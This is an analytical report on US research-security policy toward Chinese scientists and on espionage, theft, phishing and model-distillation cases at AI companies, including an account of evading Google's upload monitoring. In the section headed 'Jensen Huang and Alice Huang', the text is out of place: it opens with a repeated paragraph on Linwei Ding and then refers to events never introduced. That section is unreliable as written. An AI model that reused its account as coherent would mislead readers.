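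The other survey, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, had a response rate of under 7 percent, but it included non-Chinese scientists. About half of the Chinese scientists feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 percent of the others. This is the best evidence that the fear was specific to Chinese scientists and not just general unhappiness among academics. But the survey doesn't show how many people acted on their fear. A professor may spend years thinking about leaving but stay because of a spouse's job or a laboratory that would be hard to rebuild.

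### Comparing similar scientists

To estimate what would have happened without the crackdown, economists compare a group that was exposed to it with a similar group that was less exposed. If *T* is the average outcome in the exposed group and *C* the average in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

(*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design to compare American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with those who had other foreign collaborators. After 2018, the logarithm of citations fell by 0.96 in the first group and 0.87 in the second. Both fell because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The difference of 0.09 means that citations to the scientists with collaborators in China fell by about 9 percent relative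 to the other group. The method works only if citations in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers check by looking at the years beforehand.

Three other papers use similar designs. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines funding and changes of topic. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) covers students and researchers with Chinese names. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China.

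| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 with collaborators only in other foreign countries | 2 percent fewer papers, 10 percent fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with collaborators only in other foreign countries | 17.5 percent less federal funding a year |
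| Flynn and colleagues, on students | Doctoral students with Chinese names | Other doctoral students, 129,223 in all | 15 percent less likely to enrol in the United States |
| Flynn and colleagues, on output | 45,177 US researchers with Chinese names | 228,139 other US researchers | 8 percent fewer papers, 10 percent higher rate of giving up publishing |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China with close US ties | 17,858 with close European ties | 6 percent fewer citations, about 9 percent fewer papers in top journals |

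### American scientists with Chinese collaborators

Jia and colleagues studied the effect of the NIH's investigations, not the prosecutions. By July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases concerned activities in China or resources from there. The exposed group lost about as much at universities with no publicly known investigation as at universities with one, which suggests that caution had spread well beyond the people under scrutiny. Scientists of Asian descent made up less than a third of the exposed group. The others lost almost as many citations overall, although Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded papers.

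The team also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed the laboratory. Others had never been investigated but were reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions, where they had found graduate students and equipment in the past. Several had changed their research direction, and two thought their best work had been with colleagues in China.

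The 10 percent fall in citations may reflect lower-quality research or a reluctance to cite the exposed scientists, and Jia and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart. Some of that reluctance may have come from China. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, the share of Chinese teams' references that went to American papers fell by about 6.5 percent relative to the share that went to British papers. American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues probably had the most Chinese readers to lose. The 2 percent fall in the number of papers doesn't have this ambiguity, but it is much smaller.

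The effect on funding seems to have been larger. Li and colleagues found that federal funding fell by 17.5 percent relative to the comparison group, while funding from all sources fell by about 11 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Their data don't show whether the scientists applied less often or agencies rejected them more often, though the surveys suggest that some stopped applying.

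Many of the exposed scientists switched topics, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, those who switched lost less funding. But switching didn't help Asian scientists, early-career scientists, or scientists in the fields with the most departures from research, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

Li and colleagues also counted the scientists who published nothing for three years in a row. Before 2019, the two groups stopped publishing at the same rate. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the exposed group had stopped, compared with 5 percent of the others. People of Asian descent made up 56 percent of the exposed group and 64 percent of those who stopped.

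### Students and new graduates

Flynn and colleagues used CVs posted on ORCID, a public register of researchers, because most scientists choose where to study before they publish anything. About 24 percent of the doctoral students in their sample enrolled in the United States. After 2016 the share fell by 3.5 percentage points for students with Chinese names relative to other students, which is the source of the 15 percent in the table. The fall was 5.7 points among those whose previous degree was from a top university.

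Most of the students who stayed away went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. The estimate is rough because it relies on CVs posted on ORCID, and people who post their CVs there publish more than those who don't. Graduates with Chinese names who studied in the United States also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job there.

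The results on output are less settled. The first version of the study estimated a loss of up to 6 percent (Lim 2024, in Fortune), and the 2025 revision raised the estimate to between 8 and 11 percent, depending on the measure of output. The decline was about the same among researchers who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses. Flynn and colleagues interpret this as a response to perceived hostility, because prosecutors had little reason to pursue people without ties to China.

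### What happened to research in China

The crackdown did some damage to Chinese research, which a security official might count as a benefit. The researchers Aghion and colleagues studied published fewer papers with Americans, and their new co-authors from elsewhere were less accomplished on average. The losses were greatest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

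Aghion and colleagues also estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 and would have published 72,000 without the China Initiative. The 72,000 figure is unreliable because they attribute the whole fall in joint papers after 2018, including the fall during the pandemic, to American policy.

They estimate a loss of only 4 percent in total Chinese output. They also acknowledge that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers. Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss by 2019 among researchers in China who had relied heavily on American papers, though reading someone's work is a weaker tie than coauthoring with them.

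Collaboration between the two countries declined. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint research in critical technologies peaked in 2019 after decades of growth, although the United States remains China's largest partner. The decline seems to have hurt research in both countries. Jia and colleagues found that the fields where American scientists lost the most citations grew more slowly in both China and the United States, relative to 48 other countries.

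### Other possible causes

The pandemic can't have started these declines, because Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019 and the losses that Jia and colleagues measured began that year. But two of the three later years in Jia's study were pandemic years, when travel restrictions probably made it harder to work with China than with Europe. Leaving out papers about COVID-19 didn't change the result, but the restrictions could still have affected research on other subjects.

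Visa limits probably discouraged some students. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes long delays that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. However, Flynn and colleagues cite data showing no jump in visa refusals in 2016, when enrolment began to fall. They also obtained application figures from two universities. Chinese applications fell sharply at the one in a Republican-leaning state but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. This suggests that the political climate played a role, although data from two universities are very weak evidence. Visa rules also can't directly explain losses among American citizens.

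Chinese recruitment is a stronger rival explanation, at least for departures. China had been offering returning scientists money and prestige since the 2000s through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. If American hostility were the main cause, departures to every destination should have grown. The ICAS percentages imply that moves to China more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from about 770 to 1,760, while moves to other countries rose by less than 40 percent. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some people who left out of fear would have chosen China for family or language reasons.

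The differences between fields also count against a simple explanation. Between 2018 and 2021, departures to China rose by 22 percent in the life sciences, where the NIH was investigating, and by more than 50 percent in both other science groups.

### How much the crackdown explains

Departures were already increasing before 2018, as *State Level Representation of Chinese Scholars Mobility* (2024) also found for 2009–2018. The published version of Xie's study, quoted in Chemistry World, describes the departure rate as 75 percent higher in the last three years. If this compares average levels, a steady rise could produce most of the difference. Moves to China rose from 370 in 2010 to 1,062 in 2018. If they had risen by the same number every year through 2021, the average for 2019–2021 would have been 72 percent above the average for 2010–2018.

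The number of extra departures therefore depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. Xie and colleagues counted 3,878 moves to China in 2019–2021:

- If moves had stayed at the 2018 level, there would have been 3,186, so 18 percent of the actual moves were extra.
- If they had kept rising by the same number each year as in 2010–2018, there would have been about 3,705, so 4 percent were extra.
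- If they had kept growing by the same percentage each year, about 14 percent, there would have been about 4,170, more than actually occurred.

The first assumption is hard to defend, because moves to China had risen every year since 2010. Under the other two, the crackdown appears to explain at most about one in twenty of the departures. The true share could be higher if the pandemic kept people from moving in 2020 and 2021.

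The China Initiative can't explain most of the fall in student enrolment either. It began in November 2018, after three of the four cohorts that Flynn and colleagues studied had enrolled, and by then the gap had reached five percentage points. Even hostile campaign rhetoric can't easily explain the start of the decline, because most students who enrolled in autumn 2016 would have applied the previous winter, before Donald Trump won the Republican nomination. The fall in papers from 2016 onward is similarly hard to explain, since research usually takes a year or more to appear.

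The evidence that the crackdown caused losses is stronger for scientists with Chinese collaborators, because their losses began when it did. If the crackdown caused the whole difference that Li and colleagues found, it accounts for roughly three in eight of the exposed scientists who stopped publishing by the end of 2021. Likewise, the crackdown can explain at most the 2 percent loss of papers and 10 percent loss of citations that Jia found among life scientists. Neither study can separate the effects of the prosecutions from those of the NIH investigations, which began three months earlier, or of the broader worsening of relations with China.

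### Computer scientists and AI researchers

None of these studies isolates computer science. Li and colleagues, who group computing with engineering, found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in that group and in mathematics and the physical sciences. Some of the computer scientists may have joined companies that keep their research secret, which would be a loss to open science but not to the United States.

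In the forum's survey, the odds of being afraid to conduct research were about twice as high for engineers and computer scientists as for mathematicians and physical scientists. The engineers and computer scientists were also more likely to consider avoiding federal grants, but no more likely to think about moving abroad. An AI company's staff don't depend on federal grants, so they have less reason to fear a mistake on a disclosure form.

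Some prominent AI researchers did leave. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a CNN tally, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs in China since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports more than a dozen very high-profile departures so far in 2026.

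These moves came at least two years after the China Initiative ended, when American research budgets were being cut and investment in China was rising. The tallies also have no comparison group. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, question whether such departures hurt the United States as much as news coverage implies. But Chinese graduates have become more likely to leave over the long term. According to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, more than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83 percent of more recent graduates.

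Evidence from private companies is scarce, and Xie and colleagues excluded people in industry from their analysis. Flynn and colleagues cite one study, by Sim and Hong (2025), which found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the American private sector put more effort into their work as tensions grew. Perhaps they did so because they felt less secure in their jobs. If so, some may also have been looking for work elsewhere.

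## Disclosure rules, visas and new investigations since 2022

Many of the Chinese American scientists who considered giving up federal grants in 2021 feared making a mistake on a form. The rules that followed the China Initiative partly addressed this fear by spelling out what researchers had to report. Since 2025, however, enforcement has toughened again, and much of it now happens through visas, border checks and funding decisions instead of trials.

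### What researchers must disclose

The disclosure rules come from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, explained how to apply it in *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022). Scientists who lead federally funded projects must list their appointments, paid or unpaid, and any part they have in a foreign government's talent programme. They must also list all the research support they have or have applied for, including free laboratory space. Under the guidance, agencies generally shouldn't require disclosures from students.

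Eric Lander, the White House science adviser, wanted model disclosure forms within 120 days, but the government took two years to require agencies to use them. *Policy Regarding Use of Common Disclosure Forms*, by his successor, Arati Prabhakar (2024), gave the larger funding agencies 90 days to submit adoption plans. By September 2025 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was using the National Science Foundation's version of the forms, according to COGR, an association of research universities.

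Clear disclosure questions shift the blame for an omission towards the researcher. The cases against Anming Hu and Gang Chen failed partly over what the two men had known or been asked to disclose. A researcher who certifies that the common form is complete but leaves off a Chinese appointment would find it much harder to plead ignorance. Prosecutors would still need to prove that the omission could have mattered to a funding decision. But someone who omits a fact that the form doesn't ask for has a strong defence.

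The guidance also tells agencies to consider the researcher's intent and knowledge of the rules, and whether the researcher came forward voluntarily. Agencies can remove one scientist from a project without cancelling the grant. But the American Institute of Physics pointed out that the guidance doesn't specify which penalty fits which violation.

Universities now share the responsibility. They must certify that they have told their researchers about the rules, and an agency can penalise a university that failed to do so or that knowingly let an incomplete application go ahead. Agencies are also instructed to share some suspected violations with other funders before a final decision, so a mistaken suspicion at one agency could harm a scientist's chances of funding at several.

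### The ban on malign talent programmes

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 bars participants in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federally funded research. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, has two parts:

- The programme offers money, travel, a title or another benefit in exchange for one of nine things. These include passing on unpublished American research without permission, recruiting other scientists, hiding the arrangement from a US funder, and taking a post that violates the terms of a grant.
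- The sponsor is China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another designated country, an organisation based in one of them, or an institution or programme on a Defense Department list.

Researchers must certify that they aren't in such a programme when they apply for a grant and every year while it lasts. The requirement doesn't apply to grants that predate it. The law also protects ordinary scientific activities such as publishing, speaking at conferences and advising foreign students, unless a listed institution or programme organises or pays for them. *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024) confirmed that the ban covers only current participation, although agencies may impose conditions on people who took part in the past.

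This rule depends largely on what a scientist has agreed to do, unlike a ban based on citizenship. But it is harder to follow than a question about appointments. A professor with an honorary title from a Chinese university must judge whether the title creates a "conflict of commitment", and then sign a statement that could lead to prosecution if it is false.

### Risk reviews by funding agencies

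The Defense Department reviews fundamental research proposals for foreign ties, including talent programmes and past funding from the four named countries, according to Stony Brook University's *Department of Defense (DoD)*. The department's first decision matrix, which tells officials how to treat each kind of tie, dates from June 2023 and was revised in May 2025 and March 2026, according to Utah State University. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns that under the latest version, certain foreign collaborations and co-authorships can affect a researcher's eligibility for funding.

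Congress has added restrictions on whole universities. The defence act for fiscal 2025 barred the Department of Defense from funding universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the department's list, and the fiscal 2026 act extended the restrictions, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU).

Under a system announced in June 2024, the National Science Foundation checks for active appointments and research support from organisations that the US government has restricted, according to the University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects*. This is fairer to researchers, who can resign from a post but can't undo a paper they lawfully published four years ago. Co-authoring a paper in an open journal also reveals no secrets, so it is at most a weak sign that someone might leak them.

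These reviews leave scientists free to publish, so agencies can argue that they respect the 1985 policy on fundamental research. But a laboratory that depends on defence grants may have to choose between that funding and its Chinese colleagues. Universities have also begun doing some of the screening themselves. Caltech's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation for Fundamental Research* (2026) describes examining a researcher's earlier publications and patents when preparing a plan to reduce the risk.

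In January 2026, Congress's audit agency, GAO, compared five funding agencies' safeguards against discrimination in its report *Research Security*. The safeguards include having several people review each case and collecting demographic data to check the results. GAO found that the agencies had adopted them to varying degrees. The Energy Department disagreed with a recommendation to assess its own process, arguing that it had designed the process to be non-discriminatory. But a process designed that way can still produce unequal results.

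### Visas and access to federal laboratories

In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation, and President Biden kept the order. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But that August Trump said the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students.

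The available visa totals show little about research security. In August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, but that figure covered all nationalities, and most of the students had overstayed or broken the law.

Federal laboratories have also tightened access. The defence act for fiscal 2025 generally barred Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens from non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the Energy Secretary granted a waiver. In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities and networks.

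The Energy Department also uses a risk matrix that ranks unclassified research by sensitivity before laboratory officials decide on access, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. This at least lets officials keep the less sensitive parts of a laboratory open, whereas NASA's restriction applies to astronomers and rocket engineers alike.

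### The smuggling cases

The best-known prosecutions of this period concern biological materials that researchers brought or sent into the United States. Gioia (2025), in *What Ever Happened to the Michigan Fungus Smugglers?*, recounts the case that began the publicity in June 2025. Prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, over a fungus that damages wheat and is already common on American farms. Jian pleaded guilty that November, was sentenced to the five months she had already served, and was to be deported. 张 (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reported that a prosecutor in a Michigan smuggling case acknowledged having no evidence of malice.

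Prosecutors charged at least six Chinese researchers linked to the university with such offences in 2025, by The Blaze's count. In November they also charged Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University with smuggling *E. coli* material. Xiang spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

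A mislabelled package or a lie to a customs officer is easier to prove than a scheme to defraud a funding agency, which probably explains why prosecutors have done better in these cases than in the China Initiative's academic ones. The import rules also help keep out new plant diseases, which could do great damage. But Jian and Xiang were convicted of bringing material into the country, so neither case shows that anyone took American secrets. A foreign researcher in jail also has a strong incentive to plead guilty if that is the quickest way home.

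Two other cases are closer to espionage, though both were still allegations when they became public. In May 2026 investigators accused Chuan Wang, a former University of Michigan researcher, of claiming modest jobs on visa applications although he was publicly known in China for his military drones (Terrill 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*). If true, this would be a more specific warning sign than the hospital jobs in some of the 2020 visa cases. In November a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen for allegedly gathering intelligence on repeated trips under cover of a think-tank job (CBS News, *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.*).

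### Is it a second China Initiative?

Congress has not formally revived the programme. The House passed a bill to do so in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters then tried to revive it through a spending bill for fiscal 2026, but Samson reports that lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations objected.

Defence lawyers argue that the China Initiative has in effect resumed without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Fisher described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Some of his clients had their homes searched, and others were stopped by border officers. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer,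 told the same panel that the authorities had moved from criminal cases to civil enforcement, which he described as less visible but more effective.

Lawyers like Fisher see investigations that never appear in court records, so their accounts are valuable. But these accounts don't show how many investigations there are, and Fisher's work for Chen may have brought him more clients of this kind even if the number of investigations hadn't changed.

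Officials present the cases as ordinary enforcement against a real threat. Jerome Gorgon, the US attorney in Detroit, called the Michigan cases part of "a long and alarming pattern of criminal activities". A customs official, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Dave Bondy, described the import rules as strict but clear and said breaking them undermined the work of other visiting scholars. At a House hearing in June, the Republican chairman of the China committee, John Moolenaar, accused Beijing of an "epic campaign" of espionage and covert influence, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Alarm bell for us*. He cited a former California mayor who had pleaded guilty to acting as a Chinese agent. Her case is good evidence of covert influence in local politics but has little bearing on whether investigators are choosing the right scientists.

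The death of Danhao Wang, an assistant research scientist in electrical engineering at the University of Michigan, drew attention to interviews that don't lead to charges. CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead* confirmed that he died in March 2026, shortly after speaking with federal investigators. A campus police report obtained by the Detroit Free Press identified them as two Homeland Security employees, who spoke with him for about 40 minutes on 18 March. He died after an incident on campus the next night, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, according to *新进展！中国学者在美国坠楼疑云，一重要涉案方身份曝光* (2026), a summary of the Free Press report in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报. *University of Michigan researcher’s death draws scrutiny, diplomatic tension with China* (Dailey, 2026) reported that Chinese officials allege the questioning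 was hostile. No public evidence establishes whether the questioning contributed to his death.

The union for Michigan's postdoctoral researchers, about 60 percent of whom are international, advised its members not to speak to law enforcement without a lawyer. This is sensible advice for any individual, but investigators need scientists to talk to them, as the engineer in Xu Yanjun's case did.

### Decisions that leave no verdict

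| Tool | How a person can contest a mistake | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Trial and appeal | Charges, verdicts and sentences |
| Penalty for a false or missing disclosure | The agency generally has to give its reasons and hear objections | Published bans on receiving federal funds |
| Risk review of a grant | Depends on the agency | The criteria, and sometimes totals |
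| Visa refusal or revocation | Courts rarely review refusals | Some totals, seldom the reasons |
| Border questioning | A complaint to Homeland Security | Little, unless the traveller speaks out |

Critics of the China Initiative could count its failures in court. If officials had refused the defendants visas instead, nobody, including the officials, would know how many refusals were mistaken, because nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done in an American laboratory. Officials do occasionally learn that someone they admitted was a thief, so experience tends to make them refuse more people.

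There is still a good argument for administrative tools. A lost grant does less harm than a year in jail, and critics of the prosecutions often asked for administrative penalties instead. Officials can also act on intelligence that they couldn't reveal in court. But each decision takes fewer resources than a trial, so the government can make many more of them on weaker evidence.

Publishing more data would help. GAO broke down the National Institutes of Health's foreign influence cases from 2017 to 2024 by country and citizenship, and showed which ended in resignation or dismissal. Homeland Security could similarly publish how many researchers its officers question and how often the questioning leads to a confirmed violation. These figures would give a rough measure of false positives, but they would not count any spies the officers let through.

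## Espionage and theft cases at AI companies, 2023–2026

Much of the enforcement since 2022 has focused on universities, but some former officials now regard AI companies as the more important target for foreign spies. On 21 July 2026, several of them told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the agencies fell behind because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001 from tracking the spies and researchers China was placing in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies".

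The public record includes only about half a dozen incidents of espionage or theft at AI companies and their suppliers since 2023. None is known to have involved model weights.

### OpenAI's internal messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, classed the stolen information as algorithmic secrets, meaning details of how the company develops its technology. Helen Toner served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now runs a Georgetown University research centre.

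The New York Times first made the breach of OpenAI's employee forum public in July 2024. It reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives had told staff in April 2023, but they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but it is hard to know without an outside investigation. Employees discussed technical work on the forum in front of many colleagues, which made it useful to the hacker. Discussing sensitive topics in smaller groups would probably have limited the loss.

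### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He began taking files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account by April 2023. The pages described the chips, hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Ding already had access to them through his job.

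According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding got the material past Google's monitoring by pasting it into a notes application on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDF files and uploading those. In December 2023 Google noticed an upload he had made while in China, and Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work. Google searched his earlier activity only later that month, 19 months after the uploads started, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company.

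Prosecutors argued that Ding had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the documents and never transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

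On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China gain internationally competitive computing power. But he applied at the end of 2023, months after most of the copying, so the application is weak evidence of what he intended when he took the files.

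The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. Each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today (2026). Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

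In October, the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the company Ding founded in 2023, along with the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. The sanctions, which did not require a jury verdict, bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of trade secrets, so officials didn't have to show that Ding had meant to help Beijing.

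### A departing engineer and a hacked supplier

Some cases have no apparent connection to a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Its complaint alleges that Li copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot from a work laptop to personal storage shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, an American competitor. xAI expected OpenAI to benefit from the files. It says it found the copying when it reviewed its security logs after Li had resigned. Although this is only xAI's account, the method and the delay in detection it describes are much like those in Ding's case.

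Suppliers are another weak point. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner told the Senate that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A model's weights also take up several terabytes, so the breach shows that thieves can move files of that size out of a company in this industry. Mercor's customers could do little to prevent such a theft beyond choosing suppliers more carefully and sharing less data with them.

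### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

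Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company told ABC News that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (*OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026).

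Investigators later found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one of the meetings involved representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan had AI-made transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. OpenAI found the device within about two days. That is a short time to record dozens of meetings, so if the allegation is true, he had probably been recording undetected for longer.

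Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting conversations. That offence doesn't require them to prove that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign state, and their public evidence on both points is incomplete. They describe frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also say that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the country after his arrest, and that Alfozan had held a one-way ticket for 12 October.

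The messages are suspicious but ambiguous. Prosecutors say the royal repeatedly asked when Alfozan would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan answered that he would wait until his shares vested. An intelligence officer would normally want a source to stay in place, so this looks more like recruitment for a job. But recordings of OpenAI's leadership would be very useful to someone starting a job at a foreign competitor, whether or not anyone had asked for them.

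Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held, partly because the Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" share of his bail. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan was to pay half the bond himself and three old friends were to guarantee the rest.

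The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. No court has yet decided whether he made the recordings.

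### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was charged in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing systems. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. A 2025 indictment added charges of economic espionage, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

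Nvidia's board opened an investigation but doesn't think that company or national secrets were compromised. The board may be right, but it has reasons to prefer this conclusion, and a conversation between two people leaves no log to check. No public evidence so far identifies a design or document that Alice Huang obtained from him. The case against her also rests on intelligence that outsiders can't examine.

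Jensen Huang was worth cultivating because he knew Nvidia's plans and could meet President Trump and senior officials. He kept his White House access even while intelligence agencies were raising alarms about the relationship. Controls designed for ordinary employees do little to restrain a chief executive, who can usually overrule the people running them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommended in Fortune that companies train executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in when the boss won't listen. A rule requiring executives to report close foreign contacts to the board might not have prevented the affair, but it would have given the directors a reason to act sooner.

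### Impersonating AI insiders

Some attackers have used AI companies' names without breaching their systems. In February 2026 hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July the same group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages contained malware or tried to trick recipients into revealing their passwords.

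Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the security company Proofpoint linked the hackers to China through their malware, servers and choice of targets. This kind of evidence is common in hacking cases but rarely conclusive, since one group can imitate another. China has repeatedly denied such accusations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, all of whom worked on AI policy. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not steal technology.

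The same trick would work against a company's engineers, who often hear from strangers about jobs, papers and conferences. The best defences are routine, such as checking unexpected requests by phone and using a physical security key, which won't work on a fake login page.

### Copying models through their outputs

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires the least access, because the copier only needs to be a customer. A company copying a competitor's model often opens many accounts under false names or through resellers. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and academics use the technique in research. Distillation becomes contentious when the new model will compete with the original, a use the leading American companies forbid in their terms of service.

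The most detailed public accusation came from Anthropic in early 2026. It reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Checking accounts one at a time would therefore miss much of the copying, so Anthropic would have to detect groups of accounts acting together.

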